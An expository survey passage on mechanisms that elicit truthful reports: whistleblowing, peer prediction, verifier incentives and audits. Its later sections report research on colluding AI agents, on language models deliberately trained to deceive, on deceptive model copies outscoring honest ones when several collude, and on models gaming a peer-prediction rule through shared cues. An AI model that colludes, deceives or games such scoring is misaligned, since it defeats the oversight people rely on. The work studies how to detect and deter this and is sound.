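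*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar reward for teams of embodied AI agents, such as robots or vehicles that an AI model controls. These agents might conspire to monopolise well-paid tasks or skip their work. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins the team, and the first to send a valid report of collusion collects the deposits of the other colluders.

The deposit must be large enough to make reporting more profitable than colluding. Suppose *n* colluders take all *M* tasks, which pay *r* each, and do none of the work. Each colluder earns *Mr*/*n*, while a defector collects *n* − 1 deposits. The deposit must therefore be at least *Mr*/(*n*(*n* − 1)). For 100 tasks that pay 1 each, a group of five requires a deposit of 5, but a pair requires 50, half the total pay. Since the designer doesn't know how many agents might collude, she has to set the deposit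 high enough for a pair.

Colluders can deter reporting by collecting deposits of their own, which a member loses by reporting. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the reporter anonymous. The reporter uses a ring signature, which proves that some member of the team signed a message without revealing which one, and receives the money through a one-time account. They assume that the colluders then cannot tell whom to punish. This is doubtful for a pair, because the one who did not report knows that the other did. A larger group could punish reporting without identifying the reporter by agreeing that everyone forfeits the colluders' deposit after any report.

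In simulations and physical tests, a team using the scheme performed about as well as one without collusion. But the scheme relies on an honest manager, who checks each report by watching whether the accused behave as described. It therefore still needs a trusted verifier, though it helps the verifier decide where to look.

Some group members will inform only if they expect others to. *Persuasion in Evidentiary Mechanisms* (Kapon, 2023) studies a regulator who already has some evidence against two cartel members and can choose what to tell each of them. Each member prefers that the other stay silent, but would rather inform if the other informs. As a result, both may inform, or neither may do so.

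Suppose the regulator promises to tell firm A privately whenever her evidence is so strong that A should inform regardless of what firm B does. B doesn't know whether A has received this message. If B thinks it likely enough that A has, B informs to be safe. A can foresee this, so A informs even without a message.

The firms might promise each other to stay silent, but neither can believe the other, because a firm that plans to inform also wants its partner to stay silent. Kapon proves that if a firm gains more by informing when its partner also informs, the regulator does equally well whether or not the firms can talk. The regulator also does better when the firms gain unequally from the cartel. The result requires the regulator to commit in advance to what she will disclose, and it covers only cartels with two members.

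### Threats against the person who complains

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, consider a single witness who could complain about a corrupt official. In a later version, they point out that anonymity is of little use when few people know the facts. If a police officer reports the partner he patrols with, the partner will know who did it.

Suppose the witness is a clerk. The designer first announces how often she will intervene after a complaint and how often without one. The official then decides whether to take bribes and what retaliation to threaten, and the clerk decides whether to complain. The official sees only whether the designer intervenes.

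In one of their examples, bribes are worth 5 to the official, and an intervention lowers his payoff by 10 if he is corrupt and by nothing if he is honest. When he is corrupt, the clerk gains 4 from an intervention if she has complained and 1 if she hasn't. The official can punish her, but each unit of harm to her lowers his own payoff by 20.

If the designer intervenes after every complaint and never otherwise, the official can take bribes safely. He threatens the clerk with slightly more than 4 units of harm after any intervention, which outweighs what she would gain by complaining. She stays silent, the designer doesn't intervene, and the official never has to carry out the threat, just as agents never have to pay a designer's off-path fines.

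Suppose instead that the designer intervenes half the time after a complaint and 5.2 per cent of the time without one. The clerk now risks punishment even if she stays silent, so the official has to threaten about 4.35 units of harm to silence her. Whenever the designer intervenes without a complaint, he loses 97, 87 from carrying out the threat and 10 from the intervention. On average he loses 5, which is all he gains from the bribes. If he makes no threat, the clerk complains and he loses 10 half the time, again an average of 5, so he has no reason to take bribes either way.

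The next table compares four policies. The third column shows the probability that the clerk complained, given that the designer intervened, if the official initially put that probability at 50%. The last column shows the official's average loss if he takes bribes and silences the clerk.

| Intervenes after a complaint | Intervenes without one | Chance that the clerk complained | Official's loss |
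|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 1% | 98% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 5.2% | 91% | 5.0 |
| 100% | 10.3% | 91% | 10.0 |

Even under a policy just strong enough to deter bribery, an intervention is strong evidence of a complaint. The clerk is safe mainly because silencing her has become expensive, and much less because the official is unsure whether she complained. Always intervening after a complaint would also deter him, as the last row shows, but the designer would then have to intervene against honest officials twice as often.

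The official could instead pay the clerk to keep quiet, but he would have to pay every time she did, whereas a threat costs him money only when he carries it out.

A designer who receives no complaints cannot tell whether officials are honest or witnesses are afraid. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that under any single policy, the number of complaints is consistent with any level of corruption. She can learn more by raising the rates at which she intervenes after a complaint and after silence in the same proportion. A witness's message then changes only if the official's behaviour does, and officials can only become more honest. If complaints fall from 30 to 12 per cent of cases, at least 18 per cent of officials must have stopped taking bribes. The inference holds even if some witnesses complain maliciously about honest officials. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise a designer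 to protect witnesses well enough that they complain, and then to intervene more often while keeping the ratio between the two rates fixed.

### A limit on what one report can reveal

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, set a stricter standard that doesn't depend on the culprit's costs. They are partly concerned with AI developers, whose staff may notice risks before outsiders do. In their model, an auditor receives reports about several organisations and repeatedly chooses one to audit. The organisations see these choices and know the rule the auditor uses to make them.

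The auditor guarantees that adding or removing one report changes the probability of any set of audit sequences by at most *δ*. Studying the audits can then improve an organisation's chance of guessing whether someone filed a particular report by at most *δ*/2. With *δ* = 0.1, an organisation that would otherwise guess right half the time would guess right at most 55 per cent of the time. In the example with the clerk, the official would guess right about 72 per cent of the time under the policy that just deters bribery.

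The simplest way to meet the guarantee is to ignore the reports some of the time and pick an organisation to audit at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this is barely better than always ignoring them. With ten organisations, purely random audits miss the most-reported one 90 per cent of the time, and with *δ* = 0.1 this method still misses it at least 80 per cent of the time.

An alternative method adds random noise to a running count of reports about each organisation and audits the one with the highest noisy count. The audited organisation's count then resets to zero. As one organisation's count rises further above the others, the noise matters less and the auditor selects that organisation more reliably. In simulations, this method did much better than the mixed one.

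This works when many people can report the same organisation. It does little for a lone witness, because a guarantee that her report hardly affects the audits also prevents her from triggering one. The clerk's complaint raises the chance of an intervention by 45 percentage points, which no rule with *δ* below 0.45 would allow. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to the number of reports a person files, and it holds only if the auditor never leaks them.

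### When accusing the innocent pays

Rewards and protection can encourage false reports as well as true ones. Buccirossi and colleagues model an employee who can accuse a firm in a court that makes mistakes. She receives a reward *R* if the court convicts the firm and pays a penalty *f* if it acquits. If the court convicts guilty firms with probability *g* and innocent ones with probability *w*, she accuses only guilty firms when

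*w*/(1 − *w*) < *f*/*R* < *g*/(1 − *g*).

Under these terms, she expects to gain from an accusation only if it is true, so the court's accuracy serves the same purpose as a test allocation. For a reward of 100, the penalty must lie in the following ranges.

| Convicts the guilty | Convicts the innocent | Penalties that allow only true accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 11 to 400 |
| 60% | 40% | 67 to 150 |
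| 50% | 50% | none |

The scheme cannot work if the court's verdicts are no more accurate than chance. A stricter standard of proof protects innocent firms, but it also leads the court to acquit more guilty ones. This discourages true accusations, so a stricter standard doesn't solve the problem by itself.

False accusations also give firms less reason to obey the law. Suppose the fine for a convicted firm is 100 and the court is the most accurate one in the table. If employees accuse only guilty firms, a firm saves 80 on average by obeying the law. If they accuse every firm, an innocent one loses 10 on average, so obeying the law saves only 70.

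Retaliation raises the reward an employee needs to accuse her firm. If the firm can inflict harm worth 90 on any accuser, a reward of 100 is too small, even with the most accurate court and no penalty for a failed accusation. She wins only 80 per cent of the time against a guilty firm, so the reward would have to exceed 112.50. This result suggests that countries with weak courts and poor whistleblower protection should avoid such rewards.

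Experience in the United States is more encouraging. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study in which employees uncovered 41 per cent of frauds in industries where they could claim a reward, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. They also report that false claims have not been a major problem in several US programmes.

Protection from dismissal can have the same side effect as a reward. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested this in Hamburg with 600 participants across six versions of a game. An employer could break a rule for profit at a third party's expense. An employee could report this to a prosecutor, who decided whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then dismiss the employee. Half of the employees had low productivity, and employers profited from replacing them.

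The table compares three of the versions. In the first, employees had no protection. In the second, any report protected an employee from dismissal. In the third, a report protected the employee only if an investigation confirmed it.

| | No protection | Any report | Confirmed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-productivity employees report misconduct** | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| **High-productivity employees report misconduct** | 64% | 89% | 80% |
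| **Low-productivity employees accuse an innocent employer** | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| **High-productivity employees accuse an innocent employer** | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| **Prosecutors investigate a report** | 93% | 65% | 79% |

When any report brought protection, employees reported more misconduct, but low-productivity employees also accused most of the innocent employers to keep their jobs. The share of reports that were true fell from 71 to 58 per cent, and prosecutors investigated fewer of them. Employers broke the rule at least as often as they did without protection.

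Some high-productivity employees also made false accusations, although employers almost never dismissed those who kept quiet. Employees who always made false accusations were more risk-averse than those who never did, so they may have treated a report as insurance against dismissal.

Protecting only confirmed reports removed most of the false accusations. Employers with low-productivity employees broke the rule in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent when any report brought protection. But investigations in this version always revealed the truth immediately. In another version, where investigations missed 30 per cent of the misconduct, employers broke the rule more often. Real employees may also wait years for a court to confirm their claims, and Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend limiting protection to confirmed reports as a policy.

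### Whether involuntary challenges help

Involuntary challenges do not prevent collusion, because agents who can agree on one lie in advance can also agree on all the answers that go with it. The mechanism in which agent 1 bought agent 2's silence already uses such challenges, and the review site in effect does too.

They don't prevent retaliation either. In the two-option example, the designer applies "*b* plus 4" only after a challenge. When agent 1 sees this outcome, he knows that agent 2's answer caused it, even though agent 2 never objected. He can threaten to punish agent 2 whenever this outcome occurs. If the threat works, he never has to carry it out.

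To make this threat expensive, the designer would sometimes have to apply "*b* plus 4" when nobody had challenged. She would then sometimes get an outcome she doesn't want, and she would have to make payments that were meant to stay off-path. Protection from retaliation therefore conflicts with exact full implementation. Virtual implementation allows a small chance of a wrong outcome, but that chance may be too small. In the clerk example, the designer has to intervene about a tenth as often without a complaint as after one.

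Challenge schemes do better against false accusations, whether the challenge is voluntary or not, because a test allocation makes a false challenge costly without a court. But if hurting agent 1 is worth more to agent 2 than the two units a lie costs him, he will misstate his type. As with fear of reprisal, the designer can adjust the payment if she knows how spiteful he is, but no single payment works if his spite could vary too widely.

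Asking every employee about misconduct would not have stopped the false accusations in Hamburg if giving a particular answer still protected employees from dismissal. Protecting everyone who answered, regardless of their answer, would remove this reason to lie, but the employer could never dismiss anyone.

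## Agents who see only part of the truth or must pay to see it

In the lawsuit, the firm and the supplier both knew whether the parts were defective. Suppose instead that each has tested only a small sample. Each test is right 80 per cent of the time, the two tests' errors are independent, and the parts are equally likely to be defective or sound.

Even if both parties honestly report their results, they will disagree 32 per cent of the time, and the judge will fine them both. The fine must also be larger. Anything above 100 was enough when both knew the truth, but now a supplier whose test found defects expects an honest firm to write "defective" only 68 per cent of the time. With a fine of *F*, the supplier loses 68 + 0.32*F* on average by being honest and 0.68*F* by writing "sound", so *F* must be at least 189. Each party then pays about 60 in fines per lawsuit on average, so together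 they pay more than the 100 in dispute. The judge could give each of them 60 whatever they write, but they would still bear the risk of being fined.

### Challenging someone who may be right

A challenge also works less well when the challenger is unsure whether the other agent is right. In the two-option example, suppose each agent sees a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the designer wants *b* only if both signals point to state 2. She offers agent 2 "*b* plus *t*" for contesting a report of state 1. Agent 2 still values *a* at 10, and *b* at 4 in state 1 and 8 in state 2, but he no longer knows which state holds.

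Suppose agent 1 reports state 1, but another agent's signal points to state 2. How the other agent interprets the report depends on how he thinks agent 1 behaves.

| Agent 1's behaviour | Chance of state 2 | Average value of *b* | Agent 2 objects if *t* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 50% | 6 | above 4 |
| Always reports state 1 | 80% | 7.2 | above 2.8 |

An honest report from agent 1 cancels out agent 2's own signal, whereas a report that agent 1 would have made anyway gives agent 2 no information. A payment above 2.8 and up to 4 therefore leads agent 2 to object to the habitual lie but not to honest reports. When agent 2 knew the state, any payment above 2 and up to 6 worked. If the signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, the payment must be between 3.6 and 4, and if they are no better than a coin toss, no payment works.

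The general condition is Bayesian monotonicity, which Matthew Jackson set out in *Bayesian Implementation* (1991). A shared lie is now a deception, meaning a rule that tells each agent what to report for each thing he might see. For every deception that would change the outcome, there must be an agent and an alternative plan that meet two requirements:

- If everyone follows the deception, the agent expects to gain from the alternative after at least one of the things he might see.
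- If the others are honest, he never expects to gain from it, whatever he has seen.

The alternative plan replaces the test allocation. It must benefit the challenger on average over everything the challenger thinks the others may have seen, so the designer must know the agents' beliefs as well as their preferences.

She also needs honest reporting to be an equilibrium. With three or more agents who all know the state, it always is, because she can ignore a lone dissenter. But an agent who alone has seen something can lie about it without contradicting anyone. Jackson proved that both conditions are necessary. In economic settings with at least three agents, they are also sufficient together with a technical requirement.

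### Paying for a statistical match

Some agents don't care what the designer does with their answers, so she can't build a test from their preferences. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction, which pays each agent according to how well his report predicts someone else's. The review site in the plumber example used such a scheme.

Suppose a website asks two guests whether a hotel was quiet. Their experiences have the following joint distribution.

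| | Guest 2 finds it quiet | Guest 2 finds it noisy |
|---|---|---|
| **Guest 1 finds it quiet** | 60% | 15% |
| **Guest 1 finds it noisy** | 15% | 10% |

A guest who had a quiet stay thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other guest also had a quiet stay. A guest who had a noisy stay puts the chance that the other's was quiet at 60 per cent, which is still more than half. If the site simply paid for agreement, a guest who had a noisy stay would therefore say "quiet".

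The site can instead treat each answer as a forecast of the other guest's answer. It reads "quiet" as a forecast of 80 per cent and "noisy" as a forecast of 60 per cent, and scores them with the quadratic formula that Banerjee and Chen use for uncertain evidence. The payments in dollars are as follows.

| | Other says "quiet" | Other says "noisy" |
|---|---|---|
| **Says "quiet"** | 0.92 | −0.28 |
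| **Says "noisy"** | 0.68 | 0.28 |

If the other guest is honest, a guest with a quiet room earns 68 cents on average by telling the truth and 60 cents by lying, while a guest with a noisy room earns 52 cents by telling the truth and 44 cents by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which each guest earns 64 cents on average. But if both guests always say "quiet", each earns 92 cents, and this is also an equilibrium.

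Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that every scheme of this kind with finitely many possible reports has an equilibrium that reveals nothing. The guests' payoffs depend only on what they write, so the payment table defines a finite game. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and guests can play this one without considering their stay.

The site also had to know the joint distribution to set its payments. Waggoner and Chen show that no fixed payment rule can make honesty strictly best for every pattern of information. They prove this with a case where one expert reports alongside people who have seen nothing relevant. Because the others' reports don't vary with the truth, neither does the expert's highest-paying report.

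Paying people simply for agreeing can even lead someone who knows the answer to give the wrong one. In one of their examples, the right answer is "yes" in state 1 and "no" in states 2 and 3, which have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. Player 1 can tell whether the state is 1, so she always knows the answer. Player 2 can tell only whether it is state 3, so his honest best guess is "no" in state 3 and "yes" otherwise. When player 1 knows that the answer is "no", she expects him to say "yes" 58 per cent of the time, so she says "yes" too. He then does best to say "yes" in every state, so both say "yes" whatever the truth.

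A judge with a little information of her own can do better. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge who must choose between an expert who knows a number and a quack who knows nothing about it. Each wants to be chosen. The judge has a rough estimate of the number, with a known maximum error, and rejects any claim that her estimate rules out. If both claims are possible, she favours the more extreme one, which removes the quack's incentive to make safe, moderate claims. In her best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth. One of the paper's applications is a person comparing the answers of two chatbots, only one of which has access to the relevant facts.

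### Swapped labels

Later schemes ask agents for the joint distribution, so the designer doesn't need to know it. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, each agent reports what he saw and forecasts what the others will report. The designer could then hope to make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other, so that agents would choose it.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that this is impossible. Suppose the percentages are reversed at a second hotel, so that both guests have a noisy stay 60 per cent of the time and both have a quiet one 10 per cent of the time. If the guests there agree to swap the two words and otherwise follow the rules, they send the same reports and forecasts, with the same probabilities, as honest guests at the first hotel. A site that sees only reports and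 forecasts must therefore pay both pairs the same.

By the same argument, guests who swap words at the first hotel earn what honest guests earn at the second. So no payment rule can make honesty pay strictly more than swapping at both hotels, because if honesty paid more at the first, swapping would pay more at the second. A site that already knows which hotel is quiet doesn't have this problem. Under the payments in the table, for instance, swapping is not an equilibrium at the first hotel, because a guest with a noisy room would earn more by saying "noisy".

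Kong and Schoenebeck also design a rule that comes close to the goal. Their Disagreement Mechanism rewards each agent for agreeing with others but pays everyone more when the reports as a whole vary. Colluding agents will want to agree with each other, which lowers their total pay. Agents then earn the same from honesty as from swapping labels, and strictly more than in any other equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy. Agents who use different strategies may earn slightly more, but this advantage disappears as the number of agents grows. Swapping labels takes a lot of coordination, so agents are unlikely to do it by accident, though a group that colludes deliberately could manage it.

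A challenge scheme is less vulnerable to swapped labels because it relies on what agents want rather than on how well their reports match. If agent 2 calls himself type 1 when he is type 2, he gives up "*b* plus 4", which he wants, even if the agents have agreed to swap the labels. But such a scheme would not work for the hotel guests, who have no stake in the outcome.

### Checking when nobody cheats

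So far, agents have received their information for free. If they have to pay for it, they may decide not to look.

The problem is well known in work on blockchains, where it is called the verifier's dilemma. Blockchains are records that many computers keep jointly without a central authority. Some blockchain projects pay one computer, the prover, to carry out a long calculation, such as training a machine-learning model, and pay others to verify it. If the rules deter the prover from cheating, every calculation is correct, so a verifier can report "success" without checking. But if no verifier checks, the prover can cheat.

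*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) considers verifiers who can report only "success" or "fail", where an honest calculation always passes and checking is costly. It proves that no payment rule then has a pure equilibrium in which the prover and the verifiers all behave honestly, because if everyone else is honest, a verifier can skip the check, send the same report and save the cost.

Bigger rewards reduce cheating but cannot eliminate it. If a check costs 1 and catching a cheat earns 20, verifiers check only if they expect at least one calculation in 20 to be false. With a reward of 100, the threshold falls to one in 100.

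The buyer and seller's contract has the same weakness if the seller must pay to learn what the good is worth to the buyer. If the buyer always tells the truth, the seller has nothing to challenge and no reason to pay. If both must report the value at the same time, she does have a reason to pay, because she might be fined for guessing wrong. The dilemma therefore depends on the honest answer being predictable.

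Several projects plant harmless markers, called flags, for verifiers to find, which makes the result of a check unpredictable. But someone then has to confirm that a verifier really found a flag. Zhao and colleagues replace this confirmation with peer prediction, which pays each verifier according to how his report compares with another's. In their worked example, half of the stages of a calculation contain one of two kinds of flag, and each verifier inspects a random half of the stages. The table shows what a verifier earns on average, after costs, if the other verifier is honest. It assumes that the prover doesn't cheat, except in the row for a false stage.

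| Verifier's behaviour | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Follows the procedure, finds nothing and says so | 0.22 |
| Finds a flag and reports it | 0.47 |
| Finds a false stage and reports it | 0.20 |
| Doesn't check and reports nothing found | −0.22 |
| Doesn't check and reports a flag | −0.90 |
| Doesn't check and reports a false stage | −0.20 |

A verifier who checks a calculation and then misreports the result also loses money. The incentives hold as long as fewer than 4.5 per cent of the calculations are false, including when none are, which resolves the dilemma as stated in the theorem. Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist whenever an honest calculation never looks false and each possible finding leads a verifier to a sufficiently different forecast of the other's report. For larger groups, they average the payments over all pairs.

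This solution has the usual weakness of peer prediction. There is also an equilibrium in which both verifiers skip the checking and always report that they found nothing. Each then earns 2.10 and pays no costs, whereas two honest verifiers earn about 0.28 each. The flags give a verifier a reason to check only if he believes the others are checking.

With the payments in this example, the scheme's guarantee tolerates misbehaviour by only about 1.4 per cent of a verifier's peers, so a verifier needs 74 peers before the guarantee allows for one who misbehaves. Colluders can also gain by having one of them check while the rest copy the result. Zhao and colleagues consider this fairly harmless because someone has still done the checking.

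### Language models scored by their peers

Researchers have begun to apply peer prediction to language models, whose answers people often cannot check. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had one model answer questions and three others label each answer correct or incorrect. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

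The payment rule, which Yuqing Kong developed, splits a batch of questions into two halves. For each half, it multiplies the number of times two models both output "correct" by the number of times both output "incorrect", then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. Each model's payment is the product of the results for the two halves, summed over its peers.

Suppose each half has four questions, and two models agree that two answers are correct and two are incorrect. Each half then scores 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, and the payment is 4 × 4 = 16. The most obvious lazy strategy, always saying "correct", scores zero and earns nothing. A model that reverses all its labels scores −4 in each half and still earns (−4) × (−4) = 16. Zhao and colleagues reject this rule for verifiers because a verifier who reversed every report would lose nothing.

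The three judges adjusted their labels over ten rounds towards those that earned higher rewards, while the models' parameters stayed the same. The table compares the accuracy of their final majority vote with that of the best of four other methods, which also used majority votes.

| Test | Best other method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
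| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The weaker judges improved most. One rose from 57 to 86 per cent on ARC-Challenge, close to the other two. But on GPQA, all the methods scored below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing on questions with four options. The scheme seems to help models pool what they know, but it did not help much on questions that were too hard for all of them.

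Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train models that are stronger than their supervisor. Several models answer a question in free text. A separate and often much smaller model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another model's answer. If *A* is the answer being scored and *B* is the one the expert predicts, the score for *A* is

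log P(*B* given *A*) − log P(*B*).

The better an answer helps the expert predict the other answers, the higher its reward. If all the models and the expert start from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. If their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough models and experts drawn from the same population.

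For the training test, Qiu and colleagues first used 50,000 false answers to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using scores from an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

Qiu and colleagues evaluated models of up to 405 billion parameters on about 37,000 questions. When a model judged answers directly, its verdicts were worse than random guesses against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it generally detected deception better as the gap widened. They suggest that an expert who can't solve the problem relies more on the answer it has just read, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more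 and therefore scores lower. They found the same trend with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

The results varied widely with the choice of models. The honest copy of a model scored higher than the deceptive copy on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the pairing. Scores from larger experts could also be a poor guide to correctness. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. The method therefore seems most useful when no judge of comparable strength is available.

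### Errors that models share

Peer prediction rewards agents for what their reports have in common, which may be a shared mistake. Chen, Zhu and colleagues assume that the models' labels are independent once the true answer is fixed. They justify this by running the models separately, but they don't test it. Models with similar training can still make the same mistakes when run separately. In their experiment, one judge was the same model that wrote the answers, and another came from the same family. These models probably shared some errors, though it is unclear how many.

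When models share a misconception, their honest reports of it match and earn as much as honest reports of the truth. Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of shared falsehoods using four copies of one model and an expert with 7 billion parameters. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Using models from different families didn't change the overall trend, so the method does more than reward similarity. The correlation between scores and accuracy across subjects was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

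Shared errors can also undermine the guarantee that honesty pays best. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and each model can independently judge correctness with 80 per cent accuracy. Half of the answers are also long, and length is unrelated to correctness. If two models honestly report their judgements, they agree 68 per cent of the time. If both say "correct" for long answers and "incorrect" for short ones, they always agree, and Kong's rule pays them almost eight times as much on average. Neither can then gain by switching to honest reports. The proof that honesty pays best excludes this case by assuming that each model sees only its own judgement of whether an answer is correct.

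## What a neutral auditor adds and what it costs

Language models with the same misconception can confirm each other's mistakes, and hotel guests who always write "quiet", whether or not the hotel is, agree perfectly. A designer who can check the facts directly avoids both problems. In the branch of economics called costly state verification, an auditor can learn the true state, but each check costs money, so the designer wants as few checks as possible.

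### How often to check

In the earlier example, a good is worth either 10 or 14 to a buyer, who announces its value and pays that price. An auditor now checks some of the announcements of 10. If the auditor finds that the good is worth 14, the buyer pays the full price of 14 and a fine of 9.

A buyer who values the good at 14 but announces 10 gains 4 if nobody checks and loses 9 if the auditor does. If the auditor checks with probability *p*, his average gain from lying is 4(1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 4 − 13*p*. Lying stops paying once *p* reaches 4/13, about 31 per cent. For any gain *g* and fine *F*, the threshold is *g*/(*g* + *F*).

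Under this rule, the seller doesn't have to know anything and the buyer's best announcement doesn't depend on what he expects her to do, so nobody has to predict how someone else will react to a challenge. The plan works here even though it fails Maskin monotonicity, because a buyer who announces 10 risks the fine only if his good is worth 14.

However, the auditor has to keep checking even when everyone is honest, because buyers would otherwise start to lie. If half of the goods are worth 10, the auditor checks about 15 of every 100 trades, which costs about 46 in total at 3 per check. The contract with a challenge stage used the same fine of 9 and cost nothing in its truthful equilibrium.

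A larger fine lets the auditor check less often. With a fine of 96 the auditor needs to check only 4 per cent of the low announcements, and with a fine of 396 only 1 per cent. In principle the designer can make the cost of auditing as small as they like, but a buyer may be unable to pay 396, and the law may not allow such a fine for a lie that gains the buyer only 4.

### Checking before or after the decision

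*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) traces this approach to a 1979 model by Robert Townsend, in which the planner can use money and pay to check claims before deciding who gets what. In 2014, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman studied the same kind of check without money. Their planner gives a single good to one of several agents who all want it. She doesn't know how much each agent values the good, but she knows how likely each value is.

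A planner who checks before she hands over the good can refuse to give it to a liar, but if she checks afterwards, the liar already has it. In 2017, Tymofiy Mylovanov and Andriy Zapechelnyuk analysed a planner who can take back only part of what the winner received. If a university can revoke only 30 per cent of a scholarship, for example, a weak candidate who wins by lying keeps 70 per cent even if the university checks every winner. More checks therefore cannot deter a candidate who would get nothing by being honest.

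A designer in this position can make honesty more rewarding instead. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider a teacher who lets students mark their own home exams and can retest some of them in class. She chooses a cutoff *γ* and gives every honest student at least that grade. If a student reports a higher grade *t*, she retests the student with probability

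(*t* − *γ*)/(*t* + *ξ*),

where −*ξ* is the lowest grade she may give. A liar gains *t* − *γ* if she doesn't retest and loses *γ* + *ξ* if she does, so this is the same formula as for the buyer.

With a cutoff of 60 and no negative grades, she retests a third of the students who report 90 and a fifth of those who report 75. The drawback is that she gives 60 to students who deserve less. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule improves on this trade-off between retesting and overstated grades if honesty must be each student's best choice whatever the others do, and honest students must never get less than they deserve. For the actual distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college-entrance test, retesting 20 per cent of students keeps the average overstatement below 5 per cent of the grade.

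The teacher needs to know the distribution of ability only to choose the best cutoff, not to keep students honest. With many students, she can estimate the distribution from their reports. She sets each student's cutoff using only the other students' reports, so that no student can influence their own cutoff.

### Agents who pick the worst equilibrium

An audit rule, like a challenge mechanism, can have several equilibria. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) assume that the agents always settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the designer.

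In one example, an agency pays 1 to low-type applicants and 2 to high-type applicants, who are equally common. Checking a claim costs 1. A low type who claims to be high keeps the 2 but pays a penalty of 4 if the agency checks. If the agency audits claims at a rate of *p*, a low type earns 2 − 4*p* on average by lying and 1 by being honest. The only equilibrium is for everyone to claim to be high when the audit rate is below 1/4, and for everyone to be honest when it is above 1/4.

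If the agency checks exactly 1/4 of the time, low types are indifferent, so any mixture of lies and honesty is an equilibrium. In the worst of these equilibria, the agency gets 0.25 per applicant, whereas at a rate slightly above 1/4 it gets almost 1.875. The agency should therefore check slightly more often than the threshold requires. The same applies to the buyer, who is indifferent at exactly 4/13.

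If the audit budget is fixed, lying by everyone can again be an equilibrium. Suppose the agency can check only 20 of every 100 applicants and spends all its checks on high claims. If everyone is honest, it receives 50 high claims and checks 40 per cent of them, so lying earns less than honesty on average. But if all 100 applicants claim to be high, it can check only 20 per cent. Lying then earns 1.20 on average, more than honesty, so lying by everyone is also an equilibrium. Das and colleagues prove that in such a case no audit rule within the budget can eliminate this equilibrium. To eliminate it in the example, the agency would need to be able to check more than 25 of every 100 applicants.

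The method for finding a nearly optimal rule requires the designer to know the payments, the penalties, the cost of a check, what each type is worth to her and how common each type is. If she doesn't know how common the types are, she can try different audit rates over many rounds. Her average loss compared with the best fixed rule then shrinks towards zero, even if the mix of types keeps changing.

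### Audits without money

Dai and colleagues study a planner who must give a resource, such as computing time within a non-profit organisation, to one of several agents in every round. She can't charge for it or fine anyone. After each round she may check how much the winner actually valued the resource, and if she finds that the winner exaggerated, she excludes that agent from all later rounds.

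Dai and colleagues scale the values so that an agent can gain at most 1 from a single lie. If the planner checks each winner with probability *p*, an agent stays honest as long as *p* times everything it still expects to win is at least 1. With three agents, 10,000 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of checking each winner, the planner makes 100 checks on average. The paper's upper bound on the total value lost through misallocation is then 600.

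The planner can do better by adjusting how often she checks each agent to what it still has to lose. Suppose an agent expects to gain 0.2 per round. With 1,000 rounds left, it would lose 200 if excluded, so it is enough to check one in 200 of its wins. With ten rounds left, it would lose only 2, so the planner has to check half of its wins. Close to the end, the agent has so little left to lose that it may lie even if it is certain to be checked. The planner then catches and excludes it, so it can do this only once.

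To set these rates, the planner has to estimate how often each agent would win if everyone were honest, and agents might manipulate the estimate. Dai and colleagues let every agent flag an estimate as biased, which restarts the estimation. If the estimate for an agent is too high, the planner checks that agent too rarely, and the other agents flag the estimate because they would lose rounds to that agent's lies. If the estimate is too low, the agent flags it to avoid excessive checks. These flags are voluntary challenges to the planner's estimate rather than to another agent's report.

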